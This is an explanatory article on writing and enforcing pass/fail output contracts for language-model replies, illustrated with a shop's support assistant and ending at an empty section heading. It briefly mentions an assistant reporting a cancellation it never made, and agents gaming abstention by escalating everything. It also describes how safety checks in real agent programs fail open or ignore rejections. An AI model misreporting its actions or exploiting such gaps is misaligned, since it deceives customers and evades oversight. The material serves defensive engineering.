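# Output contracts for language models: writing pass/fail rules for responses and handling borderline cases

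## What is an output contract for a language model?

An output contract is a written set of conditions that a language model's response must meet to be accepted, and the procedure for applying them. Developers write these contracts because a model can word a correct answer in many ways, and because a wrong answer can look almost exactly like a correct one.

Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days after purchase, and a customer asks the shop's support assistant for the last day she can return a lamp she bought on 3 March. "You can return it until 2 April" and "Returns are open for 30 days, so April 2 is your last day" are both good replies. "You can return it until 12 April" is wrong and could cost the customer or the shop money.

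Comparing a reply with a stored expected reply is the obvious test, but it can give wrong results. If the first reply is stored, an exact comparison rejects the second, which is just as correct. Accepting any sufficiently similar reply is worse, because the wrong reply differs from the stored one by a single character, while the correct second reply shares only a few words with it. Searching for "2 April" wrongly accepts "12 April" and wrongly rejects "April 2".

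Exact comparison suits clear-cut, categorical answers, such as labelling a tweet positive or negative, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommends it for them in its documentation. It works poorly when many different replies would be acceptable. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) therefore defines the acceptable outcomes of a contract as a class, any member of which satisfies it. The class can be large even when the request is precise. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for the fastest driving route between two places, where two routes that take the same time are both correct.

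A contract for the lamp question might have three conditions, or clauses: the reply states a last return date, that date is 2 April in any format, and the reply offers no terms that aren't in the shop's policy. Each clause needs a check, which is the code, test or model call that determines whether a reply meets it.

### Contracts between pieces of software

The word "contract" comes from software engineering. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, explained the idea with a courier in Paris. The client hands over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no dimension over 2 metres, and pays 100 francs. The courier delivers it within four hours. Each side's obligation benefits the other, and the contract protects both because the client knows how much to expect and the courier knows which packages it may refuse. Under Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" rule, a client who meets the listed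 obligations owes nothing further. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing AI systems, has a similar rule that everything a grader checks should be clear from the task description.

Meyer applied the scheme to routines, the named pieces of code that a program calls to do a subtask. A precondition is what the caller must guarantee before the call, and a postcondition is what the routine must deliver on return. For example, a routine that adds a new node to a tree of data has the precondition that the new node exists. Its postcondition is that the current node has one more child than before and is the new node's parent. The bug is in the caller if the precondition fails and in the routine if the postcondition fails.

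Behind this stands a notation that the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced in 1969 and that programmers now write {P} C {Q}. It means that if P is true before the command C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. (Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, wrote P {Q} R, with the program in the middle, and meant the same thing.) His worked example is a program that divides x by y and leaves a quotient q and a remainder r. The postcondition has two parts:

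r < y and x = r + y × q

For 17 divided by 5, a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 2 satisfy both the equation and the inequality in the postcondition. A quotient of 2 and a remainder of 7 satisfy only the equation. The postcondition describes how the answer must relate to the input without giving an expected answer, so it covers every division and also applies to programs that use a different method. Hoare remarked that such assertions usually specify general properties rather than particular values, and this part of his approach carries over quite well to language models. For example, the clause "the date is 30 days after the purchase" specifies how the date must relate to the purchase, rather than a particular date.

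### When the routine is a language model

The proof does not carry over to language models. Hoare was able to derive the division triple step by step from the program's text because the text determines what the program will do. Meyer depended on this too. He used run-time checks mainly to find bugs, and he thought that once developers trusted a library, they might no longer need to monitor its postconditions.

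Now let C be a call to a language model. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the command as a prompt template that the program fills in and sends to the model. They write that the postcondition of such a command "never holds by construction". The program's code does not fix the reply, which varies from one run to the next. Text in the input can also steer the reply, including text planted by an attacker. Testing can sample this behaviour but cannot establish what the next call will return. The postcondition holds only where something checks it, and real programs often leave conditions unchecked.

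An instruction in the prompt, such as "always give the return deadline as a date", is a request to the model and does not count as a check. Weng and colleagues call such a condition prompt-only, and they reserve the term code-checked for conditions that the program itself tests, rejecting or repairing a reply that fails. The instruction may still help a lot by making acceptable replies more frequent. In *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, Leoveanu-Condrei (2025) accounts for this by adding a success probability to the triple, estimated as the share of repeated runs in which every condition passes. If 940 of 1,000 runs pass, the estimate is 0.94. This is useful for choosing between two models or two prompts, but it can't show whether the reply being sent to a customer meets the conditions.

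In Meyer's scheme, a broken postcondition is a bug, and somebody repairs the routine. With a language model, the developer has to expect some failures, plan for them, and keep the check running indefinitely. The check ensures that the program uses only replies that pass, but it doesn't improve the model, and how useful that guarantee is depends entirely on the check.

### Three kinds of check

A deterministic check is ordinary code that always gives the same verdict on the same text. It might compare strings, confirm that the reply follows a required data format, or confirm that a cited document exists. For the lamp, a good check would extract the date from the reply, convert it to a standard form and compare it with 2 April. This would pass both good replies and fail the bad one. Anthropic lists speed, low cost and reproducibility as strengths of code checks, and their main weakness as brittleness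 towards valid variations that the programmer did not foresee (such as "the second of April"). A check on format alone is weaker still. Stoica and colleagues note that structured-output tools, which force a reply into a given schema, typically govern the reply's syntax and not its meaning. A format check would therefore pass "12 April", which is a well-formed date but the wrong one.

When the response is itself a program, a check can run it and test its output. Stoica and colleagues discuss a request for a Java program that counts how often the word "The" occurs in a file. A tester can prepare files with known counts and compare the program's output with them. Two programs that share almost no code can both pass, which string comparison would not allow. However, the tests cover only the files the tester prepared. If none of them contains a lower-case "the", the tests won't show whether the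 program distinguishes capitals. The same approach works for AI agents, systems in which a model takes actions through software tools. When an agent reports that it has booked a flight, Anthropic advises checking whether the reservation exists in the database.

Some clauses are hard to check with either method. In Anthropic's example of a refund request from a frustrated customer, one clause is that the agent showed empathy and another is that it explained the resolution clearly. A regular expression can't test for empathy, so developers use a model judge, a language model that receives the response and a clause and decides whether the response meets it. Often the judge works through a rubric, a list of clauses in natural language. Model judges can handle free-form text and nuance, but they cost more than code and may give different verdicts on the same response. Developers also need to compare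 them with human graders before relying on them. Using a model judge is somewhat circular, because the judge is also a language model and nothing in its construction guarantees that its verdict is right.

In practice a single contract mixes these methods. The refund example also has requirements that code can check: the ticket is resolved, the refund is processed and is no more than 100, the agent verified the customer's identity, and the conversation took at most ten turns. Song proposes a verdict with a code part and a model-graded part, and a run must pass both. A grader may also return Indeterminate when it cannot reach a conclusion. Song counts that as a failure under safety rules. Under quality rules, Song leaves the run out of the calculation and reports it separately. Other contracts add up weighted scores and require a minimum total, so a strong result on one clause can make up for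 a weak one elsewhere.

### Three uses

Developers apply contracts in evaluation, at run time and in training, and a wrong verdict does different damage in each.

In evaluation, a developer runs the model on a fixed set of tasks before release and counts how many responses pass. Nobody acts on the individual responses. A wrong verdict distorts the score and any decision based on it, such as which of two models to ship.

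At run time, a program checks each reply against the contract before a person or another program uses it. The layer that Leoveanu-Condrei describes validates each output and, on a failure, puts the error message into a corrective prompt and tries again, up to a set number of attempts. If every attempt fails, the program can fall back on a safe default or return the raw reply unverified, but in the second case the contract is no longer a condition of acceptance. A customer waits longer or gets a worse answer when the check rejects a good one, and she acts on a bad answer when the check lets it through.

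The third use is training. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's responses and adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A contract can supply this score, called the reward, for instance by giving 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Stoica and colleagues describe a reward model, a separate model that scores candidate solutions, as a weak form of specification, and note that the reward must be precise enough for the system to evaluate solutions automatically. Errors matter more here than in a test report because a bad response that passes earns a reward, so the model learns to produce more like it.

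One contract can serve more than one purpose. Song uses the same document to decide whether to release a new version and to classify every run in production. The consequences of an error differ between uses, so a check that is good enough for a rough comparison of two prompts may be far too loose for replies that go straight to customers.

### Errors and borderline cases

A verdict is wrong when it does not match the intended standard, which is what the contract's author wants to accept. This may differ from what the written clauses accept. Hoare considered the most important property of a program to be whether it accomplishes its user's intentions, and he offered his proofs on the condition that someone could state those intentions rigorously. Nobody has done this for a support assistant. The contract's author has a returns policy, some examples and a sense of what would annoy a customer,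 and uses the clauses to try to write this standard down.

A pass/fail rule can go wrong even in mathematics. Stoica and colleagues use "solve x³ − x = 0" as a task whose answer anyone can verify by substitution. The equation has three solutions, −1, 0 and 1. A reply that gives only x = 1 passes this check, although a teacher who set the problem would want all three.

A false pass is a response that the contract accepts but the intended standard rejects, and a false fail is the reverse. The table shows both for the lamp question, using the crude contract from earlier, which accepts any reply that contains the characters "2 April".

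| | Intended standard accepts | Intended standard rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Contract accepts** | Correct pass: "You can return it until 2 April." | False pass: "You can return it until 12 April." |
| **Contract rejects** | False fail: "Returns are open for 30 days, so April 2 is your last day." | Correct fail: "You can return it until 9 May." |

Many papers call a false pass a false positive and a false fail a false negative. These names swap when the check is meant to detect violations, because a "positive" is then a response that fails.

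Tightening a contract usually removes false passes but adds false fails, and loosening it does the reverse. Leoveanu-Condrei similarly observes that overly strict contracts make a system brittle, while permissive ones guarantee little. A better check can sometimes reduce both kinds of error, as the date-extracting check does here.

The reply "You have 30 days from the date of purchase" is a borderline case, a response on which careful people who know the intended standard can reasonably give different verdicts. Suppose two members of the shop's staff both know the policy and what the assistant is for. One would accept the reply because it is true and the customer knows when she bought the lamp. The other would reject it because the customer asked for a day and has to work it out herself. The reply doesn't fit in the table, which only works if someone can tell which column a response belongs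 in.

In a borderline case, people disagree about whether a response should pass. This differs from an error in the check, where people know the right verdict and a programmer can repair the check. The crude contract rejects the 30-day reply, for example, and changing the code won't settle whether it should. Somebody has to decide, or the contract has to provide for the disagreement.

When the check is a model judge, a borderline response is easy to confuse with an inconsistent verdict. A judge may accept "12 April" on one run and reject it on the next, but the reply is clearly wrong, and each acceptance is a false pass. Similarly, Song's Indeterminate verdict records that a grader reached no conclusion, possibly on a response that any person would immediately fail. A borderline response can also get a consistent verdict. A deterministic check returns the same result on the 30-day reply every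 time, even though the two staff members still disagree about it.

Human judgment determines which cases are borderline. Anthropic regards a good test task as one on which two domain experts would independently reach the same pass or fail verdict, and advises refining any task that falls short. That is sound advice when the author can choose the tasks, but at run time the customers choose them, and experts disagree on some of the responses however carefully they read.

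## How is an output contract written and enforced?

To write an output contract, an author collects the ways replies have gone wrong, turns them into clauses and picks a check for each clause. The author must also decide how to combine the verdicts and what the program does with a reply that fails.

Suppose the shop with the lamp also sells a monthly free-delivery membership. Members can cancel at any time and keep free delivery until the end of the month they have paid for. On 10 March a member writes "Please cancel my membership", and her paid month ends on 24 March. The assistant can cancel memberships in the shop's billing system. It must return its reply as JSON, a text format that programs can read, with one field for the end date and one for a message. A program then shows the customer the message with the end date below it.

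### From failures to clauses

Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple test tasks drawn from real failures, which they can find in the bug tracker and the support queue. It also advises including cases where the behaviour should not occur. For the shop, these would include customers who only ask how cancelling works, because a team that tests only cancellation requests may end up with an assistant that cancels too readily.

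Say the staff read their old conversations and find five failures. One reply had a friendly sentence before the JSON, so the program couldn't read it. Another gave the wrong end date. A third sent the customer to a cancellation page that doesn't exist. In one conversation the assistant reported a cancellation it hadn't made, and in another it offered a discount twice and asked for a reason before it would confirm anything.

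Each failure suggests a clause, but not every clause belongs in the contract. In their study of agent programs, Weng and colleagues admitted a clause only if it met three conditions, and contract authors can use the same test. Someone had to be able to describe a concrete failure that would occur without the clause, the clause had to accept every legitimate variation, and the other clauses could not already imply it. For the shop, "the message is under 100 words" is unnecessary if no long message has ever caused a customer trouble. "The message contains the word 'cancelled'" would reject "Done, your membership won't renew", which is a good reply. "The end date is a real calendar date" adds nothing if another clause requires the date in the billing record.

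*PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) sorts clauses in a similar way for a prompt that asks a model to list at most five highlights of a financial table. It counts the limit of five as a good criterion because the prompt states it and anyone can measure it. "No repetition" is also good because it follows from the task, even though the prompt doesn't mention it. The paper rejects "specific and not overly broad" because it is vague, and correct grammar and spelling because they aren't particular to the task. Leaving out grammar and spelling makes sense for a dataset of task-specific criteria, but a shop may well want a spelling clause for messages to its customers.

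Their dataset also gives an idea of what such clauses contain across many applications. It has 2,087 prompt templates (prompts with gaps for the user's data) that developers had shared publicly through LangChain, a maker of tools for building programs on language models. The templates come with 12,623 criteria, about six each, and the published counts by type cover 10,476 of these. The largest group, 2,393, concerns output format. Another 1,850 require the model to follow its instructions without adding anything unrequested, 1,256 require it to stay on topic, and 1,224 require particular content. Style accounts for 883 and truthfulness for 836, while 384 forbid particular terms. Criteria on format, length, choice from a fixed list, and required or forbidden terms make up just under half, and ordinary code can check most of those. Much of the remainder needs a model judge or a person.

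GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, derived these criteria from developers' prompts in three passes: it drafted a list, added what was missing, and removed whatever was wrong, redundant or hard to validate. When people checked the finished lists for 200 templates, they removed fewer than 0.2 criteria per list on average and added almost none, so the lists seem to fit the prompts well. But the lists reflect what developers ask for in prompts, which may differ from what developers check. Developers also write prompts before most failures have happened. The shop's prompt might never mention links, so the clause about them would come only from the conversation with the invented page. Even a list based on failures is provisional, because authors often change their criteria once they start grading replies.

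### A check for each clause

Here is a contract for the cancellation reply, with one clause for each failure.

| Clause | Check | If the reply fails |
|---|---|---|
| The reply is valid JSON with an end date and a message (schema) | Code parses the reply | Repair it, or try again with the error message |
| The end date matches the billing record | Code compares the two dates | Try again with the error message |
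| The message contains no web link except to the shop's help page (forbidden content) | Code searches for web addresses | Block the message and send a standard text |
| The billing system shows the membership as cancelled | Code queries the billing system | Send the case to a person |
| The message confirms the cancellation and does not press the customer to stay | Model judge | Send the case to a person |

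The schema clause is the easiest to write. The Chrome for Developers guide *Build rule-based evaluations* gives an example for an app that generates a motto and a colour scheme. One check requires all the fields, a motto within a word limit and valid colour codes. Another calculates the contrast between text and background and fails anything below 4.5 to 1. Each failure comes with a reason, such as a measured contrast of 1.66 to 1. The reason helps a developer find the fault and can be included in the prompt for a retry.

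The guide also recommends testing the checks themselves by running them on outputs whose correct verdict is known. For example, a developer can confirm that a check fails dark grey text on black. The shop could likewise confirm that a message linking to its own help page passes. Such tests find bugs in the code but not clauses missing from the contract, such as one requiring the correct date in a contract that checks only the schema.

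The model judge needs fuller instructions than the table gives. Microsoft's *Custom graders in Copilot Studio*, a guide for users of its agent-building tool, asks for a description of what the agent should do, what it must not do and how to treat ambiguous cases. The judge then picks one of several labels, each marked as a pass or a fail, and exactly one label must fit any reply. The shop could use "confirmed without pressure" as the passing label, and "confirmed with pressure" and "not confirmed" as failing ones. In the instructions, it would specify that asking the customer to reconsider counts as pressure and that one factual sentence about pausing the membership does not. Microsoft reports that ten such graders were more than 98% accurate over 540 conversations. This is the company's own figure for graders with clear instructions and labels, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on clauses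 that are hard to make clear.

Turning the judge's instructions into code takes less computation. In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) had three leading language models translate rubrics into Python programs, which then scored responses without a judge. They gave each program pairs of responses and counted how often the better one scored higher. On a benchmark of written arguments, the best program picked the better response 91% of the time, compared with 76% for a mid-sized model judge using the original rubric. The figures were 75% and 62% on general helpfulness, and 53% and 52% on medical answers, where both were close to the 50% expected by chance. The programs were also much faster, with the quickest taking about 9 milliseconds per evaluation and the judge 1.7 seconds.

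However, these are the best of nine programs on each benchmark, and the worst program did worse than the judge on all three. Choosing the better of two responses is also a different task from passing or failing one. One generated program had a stated maximum score of 20, but its parts could only add up to 19, an error that a unit test would catch. For the shop, a list of pushy phrases might work as a first filter that takes little compute, but someone would have to test it on real messages before it replaced the judge.

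### Combining the verdicts

Under the simplest rule, a reply passes only if it meets every clause. This suits the cancellation reply, since no amount of courtesy makes up for a wrong end date. The cost is that false fails accumulate. Suppose a contract has ten clauses, and each check wrongly fails 2% of good replies, independently of the others. A good reply gets past one check with probability 0.98 and past all ten with probability

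0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

so the contract rejects about 18% of good replies, although each check looks excellent on its own. In general, n checks that each wrongly fail a share e of good replies together reject 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ of them. To keep the total at 2% with ten clauses, each check may be wrong on only about 0.2% of good replies.

The 18% figure assumes that the checks' errors are independent. The total would be 2% if all ten checks wrongly rejected the same good replies, and 20% if no two ever rejected the same one, so 18% is close to the worst case. A developer can find the true figure only by running the whole contract on replies known to be good.

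Each added clause is another chance to reject a good reply by mistake, so a long list of plausible criteria can do harm. Vir and colleagues asked a small Llama model to write criteria before they had trained it for the task, and it produced an average of 28 per template, compared with about six in the reference lists. If each clause wrongly rejects 2% of good replies and the errors are independent, six clauses would reject about 11% of good replies and 28 would reject about 43%.

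The rule is good at stopping replies with several faults. If two checks each miss 20% of the faults they look for, a reply with both kinds of fault passes both only 4% of the time, again assuming independence. Only one check can catch a reply with a single fault, however long the contract is.

The alternative is to compare a weighted score with a threshold. In the version that Dhole and colleagues describe as standard for rubrics, the score is

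score = (points of the clauses met) ÷ (sum of all positive points)

Suppose the shop gives 3 points to each of the two clauses about the billing system and 2 points to each of the other three, for a total of 12. A reply whose only fault is the wrong end date scores 9/12, or 0.75, which passes at a threshold of 0.7 and fails at 0.8. A reply whose only fault is pressing the customer to stay scores 10/12, about 0.83, and passes at both. A threshold of 0.8 therefore makes both billing clauses compulsory in effect, while a reply can fail one of the other three and still pass. Choosing the points is a value judgment about which faults a customer should have to put up with.

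Clauses can also carry negative points, which lower the score when a reply has a fault but don't count in the denominator. If a reply loses 4 points for promising a refund that the policy doesn't allow, one that meets all five clauses but makes such a promise scores 8/12, about 0.67.

Dhole and colleagues object that a sum counts each clause separately, while real standards contain prerequisites, alternatives and overrides. In their medical example, when a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, a scoring program can switch to a branch that rewards other antibiotics and penalises recommending amoxicillin without a warning. The shop's contract also has readable JSON as a prerequisite. Without it, there is no end date to compare, and it would be odd to give the reply 2 points for containing no links.

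A formula can combine strict and gradual scores. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to scoring tools that the company is phasing out, gives an example in which a model must return a person's name and email address. The email scores 1 if it is exactly right and 0 otherwise, the name scores between 0 and 1 for similarity, and the result is the average. A wrong email therefore limits the score to 0.5, while a misspelt name lowers it only slightly. OpenAI recommends gradual scores for training because they give the optimiser information about which changes improve an answer. A developer might reasonably use the same clauses for a weighted score in training and an all-must-pass rule in the live product.

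Anthropic also lists a hybrid of the two rules. The shop could require every response to pass the four clauses checked by code, and award points for warmth and brevity.

The multiplication that inflates false fails also applies to repeated runs. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row only 42% of the time. Song uses repeated runs as a test before release. For safety rules, every test case must pass all of its three to five trials, while for quality rules 95% of cases might be enough. Song keeps the two kinds of rules separate because an average can hide a serious fault. In an invented example, a new prompt raises the overall pass rate from 91% to 93.5% but also leads the model to approve three product reviews that contain personal data.

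### After a failure

Retrying makes sense when the fault was a random slip. Vir and colleagues describe it as the usual response to a failed assertion. Retrying also reduces the damage from false fails. If the contract wrongly rejects 18% of good replies and the attempts are independent, it rejects two good replies in a row only about 3% of the time.

However, retries also give bad replies more chances to pass. Suppose the assistant has misunderstood the customer and every attempt is bad, and the contract misses 10% of such replies. The chance of a false pass is 10% with one attempt and 27% with three. Limiting retries therefore protects the customer as well as saving time and money.

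Repair means that the program itself corrects the reply, for instance by cutting a friendly sentence before the JSON. Weng and colleagues counted the mechanisms used after a model call, and the most common was extracting and tidying the usable part of a reply, with 557 instances. The program should run the checks again after a repair, since the repaired text has not been checked.

Blocking a reply works when the program has a safe and true text to send instead. For example, it shouldn't send "Your membership has been cancelled" if the billing system still shows the membership as active. In the table, that case goes to a staff member, who can cancel the membership by hand. A contract that refers every doubtful reply to staff may be safe but useless, because human review is slow and expensive.

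A check can also fail to produce any verdict, because the judge's reply is garbled or the billing system doesn't respond. A program fails closed if it treats this as a rejection and fails open if it treats it as a pass. OpenAI's Python graders fail closed, giving a score of 0 when the grading code crashes. Weng and colleagues found many programs that fail open. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional safety check in which a model decides whether a proposed action complies with a policy. Five of the six ways that code can finish allow the action, including when the model's reply is empty, when the program can't parse the reply and when the request fails.

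Two other programs in the study request a verdict and then misread or ignore it. STORM, which writes encyclopedia-style articles, prompts a model to judge whether a topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so a lower-case "no" approves it. In Skyvern, which operates web browsers, a policy component rejects certain clicks, but the code that performs them never reads the rejection.

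### When the right reply is an abstention

Suppose the billing system is down when the customer writes, so the assistant can't cancel her membership or look up the end date. The best reply is something like "I can't reach your billing record at the moment, so I've passed your request to a colleague." The contract in the table rejects this reply because it doesn't give an end date or confirm the cancellation. A retry with the error message "end date missing" would push the model towards inventing one.

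Song's behavior contract provides for this. It has five parts, written b = (C, I, A, V, G). The table applies them to the cancellation.

| Part | Meaning | In the cancellation contract |
|---|---|---|
| C | Context and preconditions, including the evidence the agent needs | The customer is logged in, and the billing record is available |
| I | The input the contract covers | A request to cancel a membership |
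| A | The class of acceptable outcomes | A confirmed cancellation, or an honest statement that it could not be made, with a handover to staff |
| V | The procedure that gives the verdict | The code checks and the model judge |
| G | The operating limits, such as time, cost and forbidden actions | A reply within ten seconds, and no access to other customers' records |

The class A can include outcomes in which the agent doesn't do what the customer asked. Song distinguishes three of these. The agent abstains when it withholds a conclusion because evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, and says so. It escalates when it passes the decision to a responsible person. It clarifies when it asks the caller what an ambiguous request means, for instance when the customer has two memberships. Song separates them because abstaining points to a problem with the evidence, escalating to a problem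 with the risk, and clarifying to a problem with the request.

The result then depends on whether the evidence was really missing. Song gives every required piece of evidence a status: found, searched for and absent, lookup failed, or out of date. A failed lookup must never be treated as a zero or a "no". Song demonstrates this with a small conventional program, with no language model in it, that allocates electrical power to two data centres. Demand is 600 kilowatts, one site has 400 available, and the other site's record is missing. A version with a common programming shortcut treats the missing record as zero and reports a shortage of 200 kilowatts. The version written to the contract reports insufficient evidence and names the site whose record is missing. When the second site really has zero capacity, both versions correctly report the shortage. In the shop, the contract must likewise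 distinguish "no membership found" from "the billing system did not answer".

If a contract accepts unlimited abstentions, an agent can always pass by escalating everything. Song therefore distinguishes appropriate abstentions from avoidable ones, in which the agent had the evidence and authority to act. Song then limits how often avoidable abstentions may occur. The proposal is sensible, but Song reports no measurements of it with a language model and calls a controlled study the most important next step.

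### What real programs enforce

Weng and colleagues examined how far working software follows such principles. They studied 496 call sites, the places where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply, in 40 popular open-source agent systems. These systems, which include OpenAI's Codex and Gemini CLI, total 13.4 million lines of code. A wrong reply could do real damage at many of the call sites. In 48% of cases, the model's output ran as code or determined what the program did next. In 71%, only the program or another model used the output, so no user saw it before it took effect.

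Reading the code shows which checks exist, but a missing check leaves no trace. The researchers therefore needed a standard that did not come from the code, and they built it with four separate model agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

1. The first agent read a call site and described what the call had to achieve, what the program used the output for and which variations were legitimate. Each statement had to remain true even if developers replaced the existing prompt, parser and checks.
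2. The second agent saw only this description. It listed ways in which the call could fail and derived the constraints needed to prevent them, using the three admission tests. The result was the expected contract.
3. The third agent saw only the code and extracted the constraints that the program actually had.
4. The fourth agent compared the two lists. It counted an expected constraint as satisfied only if the program enforced it at the right stage, strongly enough and on every path through the code.

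An output contract can enforce a constraint at three levels of assurance. A prompt-only constraint is the weakest, because the model may not follow the instruction. A code-checked constraint fails only if the check has a bug. A capability-bound constraint cannot fail, because the model lacks the means to break it. For example, if a shop's AI assistant has no tool for issuing refunds, it can't issue one. It could still promise a refund, so catching that would require a check on the message.

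The programs had 5,017 constraints and enforced 78% of them through code or limited capabilities. In the prompt phase, where the program composes its request, 67% of the constraints relied only on instructions to the model. Code cannot check some of these, such as an instruction to reason carefully. But 268 of them concerned form, and code could have checked them. For example, the financial system TradingAgents prompts a model for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

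Of the 2,699 expected constraints, 63% were unmet. The unmet share was highest after the call, at 72%, even though code checked 97% of the constraints that the programs did have at that stage. Programs tended to check whether a reply could be parsed but not whether its content was admissible. Only 25% of the constraints that called for a capability limit had one. Call sites whose output steered the program did little better than the others.

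As many as 82% of call sites had code checks both before and after the call, but only 26 of the 492 with a judged contract, or 5.3%, met their whole expected contract. Part of this gap arises because a call site must meet every constraint to pass. The median task that a program gave to a model had four expected constraints, and if each held independently 37% of the time, only about 2% of such tasks would meet all four. The share of expected constraints that were not fully enforced, 63%, is more informative. Constraints enforced only for some values, conditions or paths account for 39 of those 63 percentage points, and constraints with no counterpart in the code account for 15.

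All these figures depend on the expected contract, which Weng and colleagues call a "normative reconstruction". They accept that other analysts might choose slightly different constraints. A model wrote the contract by judging what each call needed, working from another model's description. Three of the paper's authors reviewed the results. Two of them independently checked every expected constraint without access to the code, and they agreed closely. However, accepting a proposed constraint is easier than writing the list, so their agreement doesn't mean that two people would produce the same contract from scratch. The developers of the 40 systems took no part, so some gaps may be risks they accepted deliberately. The possibility that the descriptions simply copied the code is a smaller concern. The reviewers flagged 48 descriptions as too close to it, and excluding those changed the share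 of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point.

The researchers screened all 1,697 gaps and found that most posed no security threat. They judged 290 technically exploitable, and in 114 of these the missing constraint would have stopped or narrowed the attack. They grouped the 114 into 60 mechanisms and triggered 38. A small patch that enforced the missing constraint stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases and blocked every variant in 23. Several of the other 15 mechanisms stayed partly open because closing them requires judging meaning, which can't be done with a pattern in code. The screening excluded gaps that only caused a failed run or a lower-quality answer, and the study left out plain chatbots, so a wrong end date in a message to a customer would not have counted as a threat.

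## What value judgments does a contract contain?

A developer can measure how often the shop's assistant gives a wrong date, but the shop has to judge for itself how much a wrong date matters compared with a good reply that the contract blocks. A contract contains several such value judgments: what each clause is for, which error is worse, how to treat a reply nobody foresaw, which customer the contract is written for, and who writes the clauses.

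### What a clause is for

The cancellation contract forbids web links except to the shop's help page, so it rejects a reply that links to a genuine government page on consumer rights. Whether that rejection is correct depends on the clause's purpose, though the wording and code are the same either way. If the clause is meant to protect customers from invented pages, the rejection is a false fail, and a better check would test whether the page exists. If it is meant to keep customers on the shop's own site, the rejection is correct.

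The clause against pressing a member to stay is a choice too, and the shop probably loses some renewals because of it. A competitor could require one discount offer in every reply to a cancellation, and a model judge could check for that just as easily.

Purpose also affects how strict a check should be. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) predicts which queries to a clinical language model will end in a rejected response, and uses the prediction either to withhold the response or to show it with a warning. Withholding does harm if the response would have been fine. At a strict setting for withholding, 88% of the selected queries were real problems and three were not, which implies that about 25 responses would be withheld in the whole test set. An unnecessary warning does little harm, so the threshold for warnings can be low enough to catch nearly every problem, though this produces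 more false alarms.

### Which error is worse

Suppose a check gives a probability p that a reply is good. Accepting the reply is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and rejecting it is a mistake with probability p. If correct verdicts cost nothing, the expected costs are

accept: (1 − p) × c(false pass)

reject: p × c(false fail)

Accepting is cheaper when the first quantity is smaller than the second. Collecting the terms with p on one side gives the acceptance threshold:

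p > c(false pass) / (c(false pass) + c(false fail))

Suppose a wrong return date costs the shop £18 on average, and a blocked good reply costs £2 of a staff member's time. A false pass then costs nine times as much as a false fail, so the threshold for passing a reply is a 90% chance that it is good (18/20). The contract should reject a reply that is 85% likely to be good. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so £180 and £20 would give the same threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule. In its example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

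If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. Elkan notes that standard classifiers, which are trained to be right as often as possible, use 0.5 implicitly. A shop that tunes its check for accuracy therefore treats a wrong date as no worse than an unnecessary handover to staff, probably without noticing.

The costs are easy to get wrong. Elkan criticises a well-known loan dataset in which refusing a good customer costs the bank 1 and refusing a bad one costs 0. The two entries should be equal, because the bank lends nothing in either case and its cash flow is the same. The shop could make a similar mistake. If every rejected reply goes to staff, each rejection costs £2, whether the reply was good or bad. Each cost in the formula must then be the difference between what the wrong verdict and the right verdict cost on the same reply. That is £18 − £2 = £16 for a bad reply and £2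 for a good one, which gives a threshold of 16/18, or about 0.89. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) treats content moderation this way, and offsets the price of a human review against the error it catches.

The correction is small here, but it grows when rejection is expensive. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give a model 1 point for a correct answer, deduct L points for a wrong one, and deduct C points when it refuses a question it could have answered. On such a question, the model should answer when its probability of being right is at least

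(L − C) / (1 + L)

For a mistake that costs 9 points, the threshold is 0.9 if refusals are free and 0.7 if each costs 2. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the version with free refusals. Test instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and would set the penalty for a mistake at t/(1 − t), which is 9 points for a target of 0.9. (For a target of 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

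Assigning penalties to errors changes which model looks best. Lei and colleagues tested 20 models on questions that had an answer and questions that called for a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, compared with 61% for GPT-5. However, Sol refused 62% of the questions it should have refused, compared with 80% for GPT-5, and its utility score was slightly lower (0.730 vs. 0.735). Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest utility score, 0.823, although it correctly answered only 62% of the answerable questions.

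The penalties behind these scores are opinions. Model judges compared four questions at a time and picked the ones where a failure would have the most and least serious consequences. Human annotators checked a selection, and the researchers set the penalty for an unnecessary refusal at 2. Someone who weighs the mistakes differently could get a different ranking from the same answers.

Whether a check is worth having also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), an output check reviewed 79 responses and blocked 13, seven of them to prompts labelled harmful and six to benign prompts. If all seven were truly harmful, and we ignore the computation the check uses, it is worth having as long as letting a harmful response through is more than six-sevenths as bad as blocking a good one. A chatbot for children would surely meet that condition. A service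 that advises doctors on poisonings might not, because a missing answer can also hurt someone.

The threshold is useless without a meaningful p. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) applied a fixed break-even rule to prompted language models. In seven set-ups, the rule deferred every ticket because the models' confidence was such a poor guide to their errors. The classifiers therefore made no automatic mistakes, but they also handled no tickets. Thresholds chosen on separate calibration data reduced the modelled cost for all four trained classifiers. Elkan similarly recommends finding the cut-off that corresponds to the intended threshold by experiment when a classifier ranks cases correctly but gives probabilities that are too extreme.

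### What an unforeseen response gets

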